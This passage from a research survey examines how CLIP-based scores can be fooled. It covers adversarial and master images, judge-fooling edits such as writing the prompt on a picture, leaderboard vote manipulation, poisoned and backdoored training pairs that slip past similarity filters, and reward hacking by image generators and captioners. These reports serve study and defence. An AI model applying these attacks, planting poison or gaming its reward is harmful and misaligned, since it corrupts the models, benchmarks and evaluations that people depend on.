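The effect carried over to captions the search had never used. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to related meanings, and a further test supports their explanation. They optimised images for half of the terms under a heading such as "dog" or "musical instrument", and the images mostly scored only slightly lower on the other half. But the main test used 25 random classes, and the images optimised for them still outscored most photographs in the remaining 975. The gap between images and texts may explain part of this, because moving an image towards the region where texts lie should raise its cosine with texts in general.

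Freiberger and colleagues tested this explanation by narrowing the gap, and the last two columns show the results. They computed the average image embedding and the average text embedding, then shifted all the image and text embeddings towards each other, which halved the distance between the averages. They chose the size of the shift so that CLIP lost as little accuracy as possible. The existing fooling images became almost useless after the shift, falling from 99.9% to 3.2% in the first row. That drop overstates the protection, because the images had been made for a different scoring rule. New images made for the shifted model still outscored between 39% and 63% of real photographs.

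These figures support a link between the gap and the vulnerability, but even with the gap halved, one meaningless image can still beat the metric most of the time. Like OpenAI's CLIP, the later image-text models BLIP and SigLIP were clearly vulnerable to the PGD version, while a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder resisted it somewhat better. A separate classifier recognised 99% of PGD images, but it had been trained on images made by the same procedure, and nobody tried to fool it.

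### Small changes that reverse a ranking

A master image for many captions needs a visible change, but a much smaller change can mislead a comparison on one caption. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, tested this on image editing, where a system receives a photograph and a text describing the desired result. They compared the outputs of Imagic, a good editing model, with the unedited photographs and with pure noise. With a perturbation of at most 2/255, the attack raised the scores of the unedited photographs and the noise and lowered those of the Imagic outputs. The table gives mean cosine similarities with the requested text.

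| Image | Ordinary CLIP, clean | Ordinary CLIP, attacked | Robust CLIP, clean | Robust CLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic's edit | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited photograph | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

Scored by ordinary CLIP, a system that only added an invisible perturbation to the photograph would easily beat Imagic. Perturbed noise would tie with Imagic's clean outputs and score far higher than the attacked ones. Even without an attack, ordinary CLIP's scores rose at first when Ganz and Elad blended random noise into Imagic's outputs.

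Ganz and Elad's robust version still scored the edited images above the unedited photographs under attack. They trained it on perturbed images, much like the adversarially trained encoders that resisted attacks on explicit-image filters, and on images optimized from noise. They generated these throughout training by changing the pixels to raise the similarity with a caption, and trained the encoder to give the results low scores. This directly targets the weakness behind CLIPMasterPrints, although they did not test it on such images. The attack reduced the edited images' lead from 0.021 to 0.009, and perturbations larger than 2/255 might eliminate it.

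Raising an image's score would be less of a problem if the perturbation also made the image look more like its caption. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested whether it does, using a classifier unrelated to CLIP. They altered photographs to raise their similarity to the name of a different class. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the cosine similarity under ordinary CLIP rose to about 0.43, well above that of a typical true match, but the classifier ranked the target class in its top five for at most 1% of the images. Within ordinary CLIP, images whose scores rose more showed no more sign of the target class than the others.

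Robust encoders gave different results. At 64/255, a plainly visible change, the cosine under the TeCoA encoder reached only 0.32, but the classifier put the target among its top five for 27% to 29% of the images. Under ordinary CLIP, the cosine was 0.49 and the share was at most 2%. So the attack on the robust encoder put more of the target into the picture, even though the score was lower. Even then, the classifier found less evidence of the target, on average, than in a half-and-half blend with a real picture of it. Yang and Zhou conclude that raised scores from different encoders can't be compared, and that anyone who cites such a score as evidence should add an independent judge and check that the judge recognises real examples.

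### More natural images and a test in greyscale

The highest-scoring CLIPMasterPrint didn't look like anything recognisable, so a person would see at a glance that something was wrong. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the picture presentable. They started from a painting of sunflowers and combined three aims: raise the average cosine with the ten artwork titles, keep the ten cosines close together, and penalise pixel values outside a chosen range. They report an average of nearly 0.66 with little loss of clarity, and 0.709 for the Mona Lisa. The penalty doesn't limit how far a pixel can move within the range, so this is not a small perturbation in the usual sense. The claim about clarity is based mainly on looking at the pictures.

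They also noticed that the altered images depended heavily on colour. Converting them to greyscale lowered their scores by 63.2% on average, but lowered those of the original images by only 8.5%. An altered image with a cosine of 0.60 would fall to about 0.22, and an ordinary one with 0.30 only to about 0.27. This suggested a simple test. For target texts $c_1,\dots,c_N$, it measures the average change

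$$D(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(c_i)\big)-\cos\big(\phi(\text{grey}(x)),\psi(c_i)\big)\Big|$$

and flags an image if its original score is high and $D$ is large both in absolute terms and relative to that score.

Chen and colleagues tried the test on photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, each paired with an altered copy, and report a result of 91%, which they call accuracy in one place and precision in another. If it is precision, 9% of the flagged images were unaltered, and we can't tell from the figure how many altered images the test missed. They also seem to have tuned the thresholds on the same images. They acknowledge that the test may not work for other attacks, particularly ones that raise the score only a little.

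They did not try it against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that such an attacker would face conflicting aims, since the colour changes that raise the score most are also the ones that greyscale conversion removes. That might lower the score an attacker can reach, but it doesn't show that the test would still detect the attacker's images. Conversion doesn't change an image that is already grey, so $D$ is zero and the test can't flag it, whatever its score. An experiment could show how high a grey image can score.

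An older idea changes the score instead of looking for altered images. *FuseDream* (2021) already described the CLIP score as open to adversarial attack in the year CLIP came out. It replaced the similarity of one image with the average over many randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly covered copies:

$$s_{\text{aug}}(x,t)=\mathbb E_{x'}\big[\cos\big(\phi(x'),\psi(t)\big)\big].$$

A perturbation has to work on most of the copies, and in *FuseDream*'s examples the averaged score was much harder to fool. But an attacker can optimise the average too. In Mavali and colleagues' tests of image detectors, the attack that remained most effective after image processing used random resizing in this way.

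### Who gains from a higher score

Freiberger and colleagues consider how a master image could be used against image search. Many search systems rank pictures by their cosine similarity to the query, so a single master image could appear at the top of the results for many searches. Someone could use this to bury pictures of a censored topic, to advertise a product under the names of competing brands, or to make a service useless. This would take far fewer images than an attack with ordinary adversarial examples, each of which targets one query. The image doesn't need to look natural if a program collects it from the web and nobody checks it.

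Researchers have a reason to raise CLIPScore when it is used to rank their systems. Deliberately perturbing the images they generate for a benchmark would be fraud, and none of these studies reports a case of it. But scores can also be inflated unintentionally whenever a developer uses a CLIP score to choose between versions of a system, to pick the best of several outputs, or as a training target. Each of these uses favours images that CLIP overrates as well as images that are better.

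In Ganz and Elad's comparison of image generators, ranking by average cosine alone would put one of the least realistic first. That generator, their smallest, creates a picture by adjusting pixels until a modified CLIP ViT-B/32 gives it a high score. Measured with the ordinary ViT-B/32, its average cosine was 0.345, just ahead of 0.343 for NÜWA, a conventional generator. But its FID, which measures how far a set of generated images differs from real ones, was 68.3, much worse than NÜWA's 12.9.

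The differences between systems on such benchmarks are also small compared with how far an attack can raise a score. CogView, another generator in that comparison, was 0.011 behind NÜWA. In the editing test, an invisible perturbation raised the cosine of unedited photographs by 0.081, about seven times as much. The images and tasks differ, so the comparison is only rough. Still, a lead of one or two hundredths means little unless the organisers know how each entrant made and selected its images. They can reduce the risk by generating the images themselves from the submitted models and scoring them with an encoder that no entrant has optimised against.

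### What has replaced CLIPScore

*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how metrics for generated images developed after CLIPScore. Some, including PickScore and ImageReward, learn from people's preferences between images. Others break the prompt into questions, such as whether the picture contains two balloons, and have a model answer them from the picture. These questions can reveal errors in counts and attributes that a single cosine similarity tends to hide. By 2025, the preferred way to judge whether an image matches its prompt was to have a VLM grade it.

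Hwang and colleagues then tried to fool eight of these judges with edits that don't require computing gradients. They used DALL·E 3 to generate 500 images that matched their prompts to varying degrees, then edited the images without improving the match. The most reliable edit was writing the prompt on the image, which raised every judge's average grade for every kind of scene. GPT-4.1's averages rose by 4% to 7%. The average from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, more than doubled for animal images, from 0.83 to 1.74. Drawing boxes around the objects raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05.

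The evidence for the other edits is weaker. Hwang and colleagues count an edit as successful if it raises the average grade at all, and 65% of the combinations of edit and scene succeeded with GPT-4o-mini. About half would have succeeded if the edits had only added random variation, but the effects of written prompts and boxes are too large and too regular to be random. Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes hardly helped. With GPT-4.1-mini, black borders raised the grade by 10.4% without the warning and by 10.1% with it. Asking the judge to choose between two images didn't solve the problem either. In four of the five kinds of scene, a set of images won more often than its rival only after it was edited.

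All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle text on a picture better. In a separate kind of attack, Wang, Pang and colleagues used computed perturbations in 2026 to make open VLMs rate unsafe images as safer, but perturbations made on one open VLM barely changed GPT-5's ratings of image quality.

A VLM judge can also be systematically wrong when another VLM has chosen the images. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) had a VLM pick the best of 16 generated images for each prompt and compared several judges' verdicts with people's. The main VLM judge passed many of the picks that were wrong. A second judge from a different model family made the same kind of mistake to a smaller degree. Its error was clear in only one of the two human checks (5.8 percentage points, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.6). So a benchmark that replaces one VLM judge with another may keep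 part of the first one's error.

All these metrics are meant to match human judgement, and some public leaderboards, often called arenas, now rank image generators by human votes. Visitors see two anonymous images for the same prompt and choose the better one. Perturbing the pixels is unlikely to sway them, but a voter who can tell which model made which image can vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed this for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models, by identifying the models behind anonymous answers with very high accuracy. The researchers told the operators in August 2024, and the operators then helped them simulate how many votes an attacker would need.

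The same approach works for images. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) found that each generator's images leave a recognisable signature in an embedding space, so an attacker can identify the generator without any training or real data. Changing a model's rank may take relatively few votes. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites one study in which 10% bad votes moved a model by up to five places, and another in which a few hundred well-placed votes raised a model's rank substantially. Both studies were of language-model leaderboards, and the figures for an image arena would depend on how many votes it collects and how close the scores are.

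## CLIP similarity as a filter for training data

People who build datasets from the web to train other models also use CLIP to filter them. They collect billions of images along with the attached text, which often has little to do with the picture. They then compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text (CLIPScore without the rescaling) and discard the pairs that score too low. Models trained on the remaining pairs usually perform better, but the filter offers much weaker protection against harmful pairs planted on purpose.

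### Cut-offs and fractions

In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped every image-text pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a value they chose by looking at examples. The larger *LAION-5B* used a cut-off of 0.28 for English pairs, scored with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and 0.26 for all others, scored with a multilingual version. This step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

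*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) kept a set fraction of pairs instead of using a fixed similarity cut-off. DataComp is a dataset benchmark in which participants filter the same pool of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, and the organisers' fixed code trains a CLIP model on each selection. The best simple CLIP filter kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), this fraction corresponds to a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14.

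Six invented pairs show how the two kinds of rule differ:

| Image | Text | Cosine | Cut-off 0.30 | Cut-off 0.28 | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book cover with only a title | The same title | 0.34 | keep | keep | keep |
| Red bicycle | "red bicycle by a brick wall" | 0.33 | keep | keep | keep |
| Bowl of soup | "easy tomato soup" | 0.29 | drop | keep | drop |
| Woman among roses | "Maria at home" | 0.25 | drop | drop | drop |
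| Dog on a beach | "our holiday, day 3" | 0.19 | drop | drop | drop |
| Company logo | "click to enlarge" | 0.14 | drop | drop | drop |

If a different encoder scored every pair 0.04 lower, roughly the difference between DataComp's two cut-offs, the 0.28 rule would also drop the soup. The top-third rule would still keep the same two pairs, but it would keep a third of any pool, even one in which no text fitted its image. The share that a fixed cut-off keeps depends on the pool as well as the encoder. A cut-off of about 0.28 kept 30% of DataComp's pool, while LAION kept only about 12% of its candidates with the same cut-off or a lower one.

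Filtering by CLIP similarity improves accuracy. At DataComp's largest scale, a model trained on the whole pool recognised 72.3% of ImageNet photographs. LAION's rule for English pairs raised this to 75.5%, and the top-30% rule raised it to 76.4%. Gadre and colleagues reached 79.2% by also requiring that an image resemble those in ImageNet, and released the filtered dataset as DataComp-1B. A stricter CLIP filter isn't always better, because every training run processes the same number of pairs and so repeats a smaller dataset more often. Accuracy was highest when the filter kept about 30% of the pairs.

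### Captions written in the picture

The book cover in the example gets the highest score, although it teaches a model little about what anything looks like. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, examined 500 pairs from LAION by hand to see how common such images are:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The visual content, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| The visual content, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
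| Both the visual content and text in the image | 19.1% |
| Only text in the image | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

In about 40% of the pairs, text in the image matched the caption, and in half of those, the text was the only match. The similarity filter had worked as intended, in that few pairs were complete mismatches, but it doesn't distinguish images that show an object from images that only show its name. In a controlled experiment, adding images that matched only through their text to the training data harmed a new model about as much as adding mislabelled images.

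Maini and colleagues built T-MARS, a filter that finds the text in each image, paints over it with the surrounding colour, and recomputes the CLIP similarity. It removes pairs that now score too low and keeps the rest for training, with their original images. On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 33.0% with T-MARS and 27.3% with the top-30% rule. Adding a second filter that looks for mislabelled pairs raised T-MARS's accuracy to 33.8%.

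T-MARS also kept fewer pairs than the top-30% rule, so masking may not account for the whole gain. A comparison on 64 million LAION pairs avoids this problem because both filters kept exactly half. T-MARS reached 32.5%. Ordinary CLIP similarity reached 25.7%, slightly less than the 26.3% without further filtering, so raising the cut-off on data that had already passed a CLIP filter didn't help.

In the hand-checked sample, T-MARS correctly removed 95 of the 103 images that matched their captions only through text, but it also wrongly removed 76 of the 234 that matched through visual content and contained no text.

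### A better classifier can be a worse filter

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of a model trained on the data it selected. They filtered the same 128 million image-text pairs with different CLIP models and trained a new model on each selection. One filter performed as well as OpenAI's CLIP despite having about 30% lower ImageNet accuracy.

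The quality of the filter's own training data mattered more. Fang and colleagues started with ten million well-matched pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered web data. The filter's ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but its usefulness as a filter dropped as soon as they added a small portion of unfiltered pairs. Perhaps a model trained on mismatched captions learns to tolerate them. This happened with ordinary web data, without an attacker.

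The best filter in "Data Filtering Networks" was trained on 357 million image-text pairs with human-checked captions. It kept the top 15% of DataComp's largest pool, and a ViT-L/14 trained on this selection reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for one trained on DataComp-1B. Some of that gain may be specific to ImageNet, because the filter was also fine-tuned on ImageNet and two captioning datasets. In a smaller experiment, this fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but the average over 38 tests by only one point.

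Adversarially trained encoders would also need a separate test as filters, because good robust accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show that they would choose good training data.

### Why a poisoned pair can pass

A poisoned pair is an image-caption pair that somebody plants in the training data to corrupt the model. The simplest kind has the wrong caption, such as a picture of a cat labelled as a dog. A similarity filter catches many of these because the caption doesn't fit the image.

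Other poisoned pairs pass the filter because CLIP scores their images and captions as similar. Some contain images altered in ways that affect the model being trained but hardly affect CLIP. Others have ordinary images and accurate captions, and poison the model through a pattern that many of the pairs share. An attacker can also check the scores in advance, since LAION and DataComp used public encoders and published their cut-offs. Even a pair with a wrong caption might pass if the attacker perturbs the image against the filter itself. Yang and Zhou's perturbations raised similarities to wrong class names far above any of the cut-offs discussed here.

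Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, explain the weakness with an approximation of how poisoned pairs affect training. Let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and let $z$ be a pattern that poisoned pairs share. The pattern's contribution to $J$ is roughly proportional to

$$I(z)=-p_z\,\langle \nabla J,\ \bar g_z\rangle ,$$

where $p_z$ is the share of poisoned pairs that carry the pattern, $\bar g_z$ is the average gradient of the training loss over those pairs, and $\nabla J$ is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to increase $J$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, hence the minus sign. The contribution is large if many pairs carry the pattern and their gradients push the same way instead of cancelling. The similarity between an image and its own text doesn't appear in the formula, so a high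 similarity puts no limit on the damage. A filter that judges pairs one at a time can't see that hundreds of them push in the same direction.

### Tests against poisoned data

*Nightshade* (2023) describes a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them without permission learns a concept wrongly. After training on enough altered pictures of dogs, for instance, the generator draws cats when asked for a dog. The researchers used 300 poisoned pairs per concept to test several defences, including a similarity filter set to discard 10% of clean LAION pairs.

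The CLIP similarity filter caught 89% of poisoned pairs with plainly wrong captions, but only 47% of Nightshade's. Removing the Nightshade pairs it caught lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points. About 159 of the 300 poisoned pairs remained, and in these experiments around 100 were enough for the attack to succeed.

The researchers attribute the low detection rate to poor transfer. The alterations mislead the part of the generator that extracts image features, but have little effect on the CLIP-type model in the filter, which still represents the image as a dog, matching the caption. Poor transfer protected the defender in most of the cases so far, but here it helps the poisoned pairs pass the filter. The researchers suggest that a filter built to share the generator's weaknesses might do better, though they did not test one. Replacing the captions with ones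 from an automatic captioning model hardly helped either, because the new captions often still named the original concept.

The study also reports a precision of 63% for Nightshade pairs. With these detection and false-alarm rates, that precision implies that roughly a quarter of the tested pairs were poisoned. Poisoned pairs would be far rarer in a real dataset, so nearly all the flagged pairs would be clean, as with detectors of perturbed uploads. False alarms are less of a problem in filtering training data than in moderation, because dataset builders already discard most of what they collect.

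Li and colleagues tested similarity filtering more broadly, against 19 attacks on CLIP-type models and vision-language models. On average, the filter removed 36.5% of poisoned pairs and 4.6% of clean ones, but results varied widely by attack. It removed more than 93% of the poison in six attacks, between 1% and 26% in eleven, and none in two. Removing pairs at random would have removed about 5% of the poison, so against several attacks the filter was hardly better than chance.

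This filter was far less strict than LAION's, which discarded most of its candidates. A stricter cut-off would remove more poisoned pairs, but if they score like clean ones, it would remove clean pairs at about the same rate.

Even a high detection rate may not stop an attack. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes an attack that works through captions. The similarity filter caught 93.7% of its poisoned pairs, and Li and colleagues' own filter, TraceGuard, caught 91.3%. When they removed only the pairs TraceGuard had caught, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing all the poisoned pairs lowered this to 1.6%.

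TraceGuard looks for patterns across the whole dataset, such as repeated phrases and images whose neighbours have unrelated captions. It removed 98.4% of the poison on average. But in a separate test, it missed the poison at all four poisoning rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tried, and attackers can succeed with far lower rates. It also removed 5% to 20% of the data in datasets that contained no poison.

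Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looked for poisoned pairs by measuring how isolated an image's embedding is from those of other images. They compared this with SafeCLIP, a training method that separates safe from risky pairs by their image-text similarity. In one attack, the attacker added a small patch only to images whose captions already named the target. SafeCLIP's AUROC was 47%, about the same as guessing, while the best isolation measure reached 97%. With a different image encoder, the AUROCs were 44% and 71%.

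These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that Huang and colleagues' detector removed only 7.4% of poisoned pairs on average. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues first trained a model on the poisoned data and used its embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to filter the data before training. It is therefore still unclear how best to detect poison before training.

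### When a few mistakes matter

A filter applied to billions of pairs will make many millions of mistakes, but most do little harm because one bad caption among two billion has almost no influence on a model. Planted pairs are dangerous when they all concern the same concept or carry the same trigger. Huang and colleagues reproduced an attack that succeeded every time when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, or about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs they used.

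They also found that this can happen by accident. The widely used dataset CC3M contains 798 similar images with an identical caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. The researchers examined a public CLIP model trained on a related dataset and recovered a pattern linked to these images. Adding the pattern to ImageNet photographs made the model misclassify 98.9% of them in the way an attacker would want. The caption seems to describe the images accurately, so a similarity filter would probably keep them.

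The number of poisoned pairs Nightshade needs grows with the number of clean pairs about the same concept, and averages about 2% of it. For a concept that appears in 50,000 of two billion pairs, an attacker needs about 1,000 poisoned pairs, or 0.00005% of the dataset. A filter that catches a share $r$ of poisoned pairs multiplies the number an attacker must plant by $1/(1-r)$. The factor is about nine for the pairs with wrong captions in the Nightshade test, but less than two for Nightshade's own pairs. Rare concepts need the most protection because they have the fewest clean pairs to outweigh the poisoned ones.

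The score can also become outdated. LAION and DataComp distribute links instead of images, so someone who gains control of a website can replace a picture after it has passed the filter. Gadre and colleagues published image hashes for DataComp that reveal such replacements, and LAION did the same for Re-LAION-5B. Hashes don't help if the image was already poisoned when the filter scored it.

### Where CLIP filtering is still in use

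OpenAI never released CLIP's training set, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the LAION datasets as the most common open data for people who reproduce or extend CLIP. Newer collections also build on them. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) draws its images from Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion pairs. Anyone who trains on these images, even with new captions, inherits the original dataset's filtering by CLIP's ViT-B/32.

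Training data can also be filtered without CLIP scores. Fang and colleagues cite work that built a competitive dataset by matching captions to keywords and limiting how often each subject appears, much as OpenAI did for the original CLIP. This avoids the weaknesses of a CLIP filter, but a poisoned pair with an ordinary caption would also match the keywords.

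## Image generators and captioners trained on CLIP-based scores

Developers also use CLIP scores to improve a model's output. An image generator can adjust a picture while generating it so that CLIP rates it as closer to the prompt, and developers can train a generator or captioning system to produce output that scores well. Both methods, like picking outputs by their CLIP score, can raise the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

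### A warning from GLIDE

OpenAI's researchers suspected the problem in the year they released CLIP. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared two ways of making a diffusion model follow a prompt. At each step of removing noise, such a model predicts the mean $\mu$ of the next, slightly cleaner picture. CLIP guidance shifts that prediction towards a higher similarity with the prompt $t$:

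$$\hat\mu=\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_x\big(\phi(x)\cdot\psi(t)\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the prediction and $s$ sets the strength. The alternative, classifier-free guidance, needs no judge. The generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the method exaggerates the difference.

At the same level of realism, measured by FID, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" and asked people to compare the pictures. The resulting ratings imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for caption match. CLIP guidance would still beat unguided pictures about 69% of the time on caption match, but its high CLIP score exaggerated the benefit. The researchers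 had chosen the strength of each method by human votes, so an excessive setting doesn't explain why CLIP guidance lost.

A CLIP model trained on noisy images guided the pictures, and a smaller one, OpenAI's public ViT-B/16, scored them. The two models shared some training data, and if the researchers' explanation is right, errors found with one carried over to the other, as perturbations do between related detectors. The votes confirm that the CLIP score ranked the two methods wrongly, but they can't show that adversarial features were the cause.

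### From one image to a whole model

CLIP guidance uses the same kind of gradient as a PGD attacker, but applies it while a picture forms. A developer can also pass the gradient on to the generator's weights. If a generator with weights $\theta$ turns noise $z$ and a prompt $t$ into an image $x=G_\theta(z,t)$, and $r$ is the score used as a reward, then

$$\nabla_\theta r=\Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x r .$$

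The factor $\nabla_x r$ is the attacker's gradient. The other factor translates a change in pixels into a change in weights.

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need this gradient. The model generates several images for a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This resembles the query attack on image detectors, which also used only the target's outputs.

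Unlike a perturbation, training a generator on a CLIP-based score has no pixel budget, and its effects are often easy to see. However, the generator is limited to images that its network can produce. A trained model can also raise the score in the same way for every prompt, while a perturbation affects only one image.

Choosing images by a CLIP-based score favors those whose scores are too high, even without an attacker. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If a developer generates many images and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of its lead over the mean score comes from quality and half from error. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, only a fifth comes from quality. Quality still rises on average in both cases, but it can fall once training leads the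 model to produce unusual images, where the score's errors may be larger than any real differences in quality.

### Captions that got worse as their score rose

In *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately used this process to find faults in CLIPScore and similar metrics. The title refers to a story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial Delhi led people to breed them.

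They first trained an ordinary captioning model on 113,287 photographs with human-written captions. In the second stage, the model wrote two captions for each photograph: $T_g$, by always taking the most probable next word, and $T_s$, by choosing words at random according to their probabilities. Training then made $T_s$ more or less likely in proportion to

$$\frac{m(T_s)-m(T_g)}{|m(T_g)|},$$

where $m$ is the metric under test.

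With CLIPScore as the metric, the average score rose from 73.5 to 77.2, while CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 110.5 to 52.6. Unusual wording alone can lower CIDEr, so Ma and colleagues read the captions and found that nearly all had become repetitive or incoherent. The original model described one picture as a dog on a rug with a tennis ball, but the new caption ended "with a white ball on a rug with a white ball and white ball". This fits earlier evidence that CLIP-type models can score a caption well without representing how its words combine.

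Metrics that don't use CLIP failed too. One of them, UMIC, is based on a different image-text model, and its developers trained it to reject artificially damaged captions. But the captioner trained on UMIC had the lowest CIDEr of all, 35.0.

Ma and colleagues then built Flaws Caption, a benchmark of 5,000 images with ten captions each, five written by people and five with faults of this kind. A metric passes if it gives its highest score to a human caption, so random choice would pass half the time. CLIPScore passed 55.2% of the time and UMIC only 31.3%.

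Their remedy, Self-Improving, retrains CLIP with the captioner's bad output as examples of captions that don't fit. This raised the result to 96.6%, while retraining on human captions alone raised it only to 56.3%. The benchmark's faults resemble those used in the retraining, so the 96.6% mainly shows that the metric learned to recognise faults already found. The captioner trained on the repaired metric provides more informative evidence, because it did not degrade in the same way. GPT-4V rated its captions 5.7 points higher than the original model's. That was one round of repair, and longer training might expose new faults.

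### Scores learned from human preferences

Developers who train image generators often use scores that other researchers have adapted to human taste. Three common ones are built on CLIP. The aesthetic score adds a small head to the image embedding from ViT-L/14 and ignores the prompt. HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore retrain CLIP on people's choices between generated images. PickScore learned from about 500,000 such choices, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), using a model in which the probability that people prefer image $A$ to image $B$ is

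$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} .$$

These scores predict preferences better than plain CLIP similarity. In the original *Human Preference Score* (2023), the new classifier identified the image that users had chosen 43.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for CLIP and 31.4% for the aesthetic score. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, measured accuracies of 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP on newer collections. But people chose between images that existing generators had made, so their choices are weak evidence about the odd images that a generator may produce after thousands of training steps to raise the score.

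### Janus-Pro trained on different rewards

The most detailed study of the result is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026). They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that both interprets and generates images, on several rewards separately. These included the second version of HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a VLM trained to judge whether an image fits its prompt. They also trained Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO combined.

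The model trained on HPS scored higher on HPS and the aesthetic score but lower on composition and consistency with the prompt. Its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The models trained on Grounding DINO or ORM improved on their own rewards but got worse on human preference and visual quality. PickScore did not rise steadily under any of the rewards.

Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, while training on the other two rewards produced plain scenes centred on a single object. All three led to structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

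To see why training hadn't removed these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, but only one contained artefacts. The table shows which image each judge scored higher.

| Judge | Based on | Clean image | Tie | Flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | CLIP | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 133 | 7 | 62 |
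| MANIQA | Image-quality network | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | VLM | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | VLM | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | VLM | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of the 202 pairs, which is consistent with chance. The aesthetic score was higher for the clean image in only 42% of pairs, so training on that score might encourage such flaws. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in most pairs, and a tie provides no training signal against the flawed image.

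Training on HPS did not always make a model worse overall. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. HPS training raised the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro's consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296 and its realism from 0.355 to 0.452. It lowered the better seven-billion-parameter version's consistency from 0.434 to 0.416 and its realism from 0.547 to 0.475. A plausible reason is that the weaker model could still improve in many real ways that also raised the reward.

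### How much of the fault lies in CLIP

Reward hacking also occurs with rewards that don't use CLIP embeddings, as Hong and colleagues' study and others have found. *DiT-Reward* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 separately on a reward built on a diffusion model and one built on a VLM. Both runs showed reward hacking at a similar stage, with rigid, front-facing subjects and invented details. Generators can exploit even a reward that only checks whether software can read the requested text. *GDRO* (2026) describes a generator that made the text so dominant that it got a perfect reward while the rest of the picture lost detail and no longer fitted the prompt.

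Replacing CLIP with another reward doesn't stop image generators from learning to exploit the reward's errors, but it affects which errors they exploit. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) associates CLIP-based rewards, PickScore and HPS with oversaturated colours, and it associates rewards for readable text with images that contain too much text. Its human raters also judged images from a model trained on PickScore to be lower in quality than the original model's.

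### How close reward hacking comes to a perturbation

*FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a small network to edit one picture, raising a chosen score while keeping the result close to the original. This falls between perturbing an image and training a whole generator. When the goal was to add sunglasses to a face, the method raised CLIPScore from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A second version, which also used the difference between the generator's predictions for the old and new descriptions, added the sunglasses but scored only 0.271.

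If these figures are plain cosines, as their size suggests, the failed edit scored higher than a typical true match. Anyone choosing between the two results by CLIPScore would pick the wrong one, though one picture doesn't show how often such edits fail.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tried to measure the connection with perturbations. They define the sharpness of a reward as

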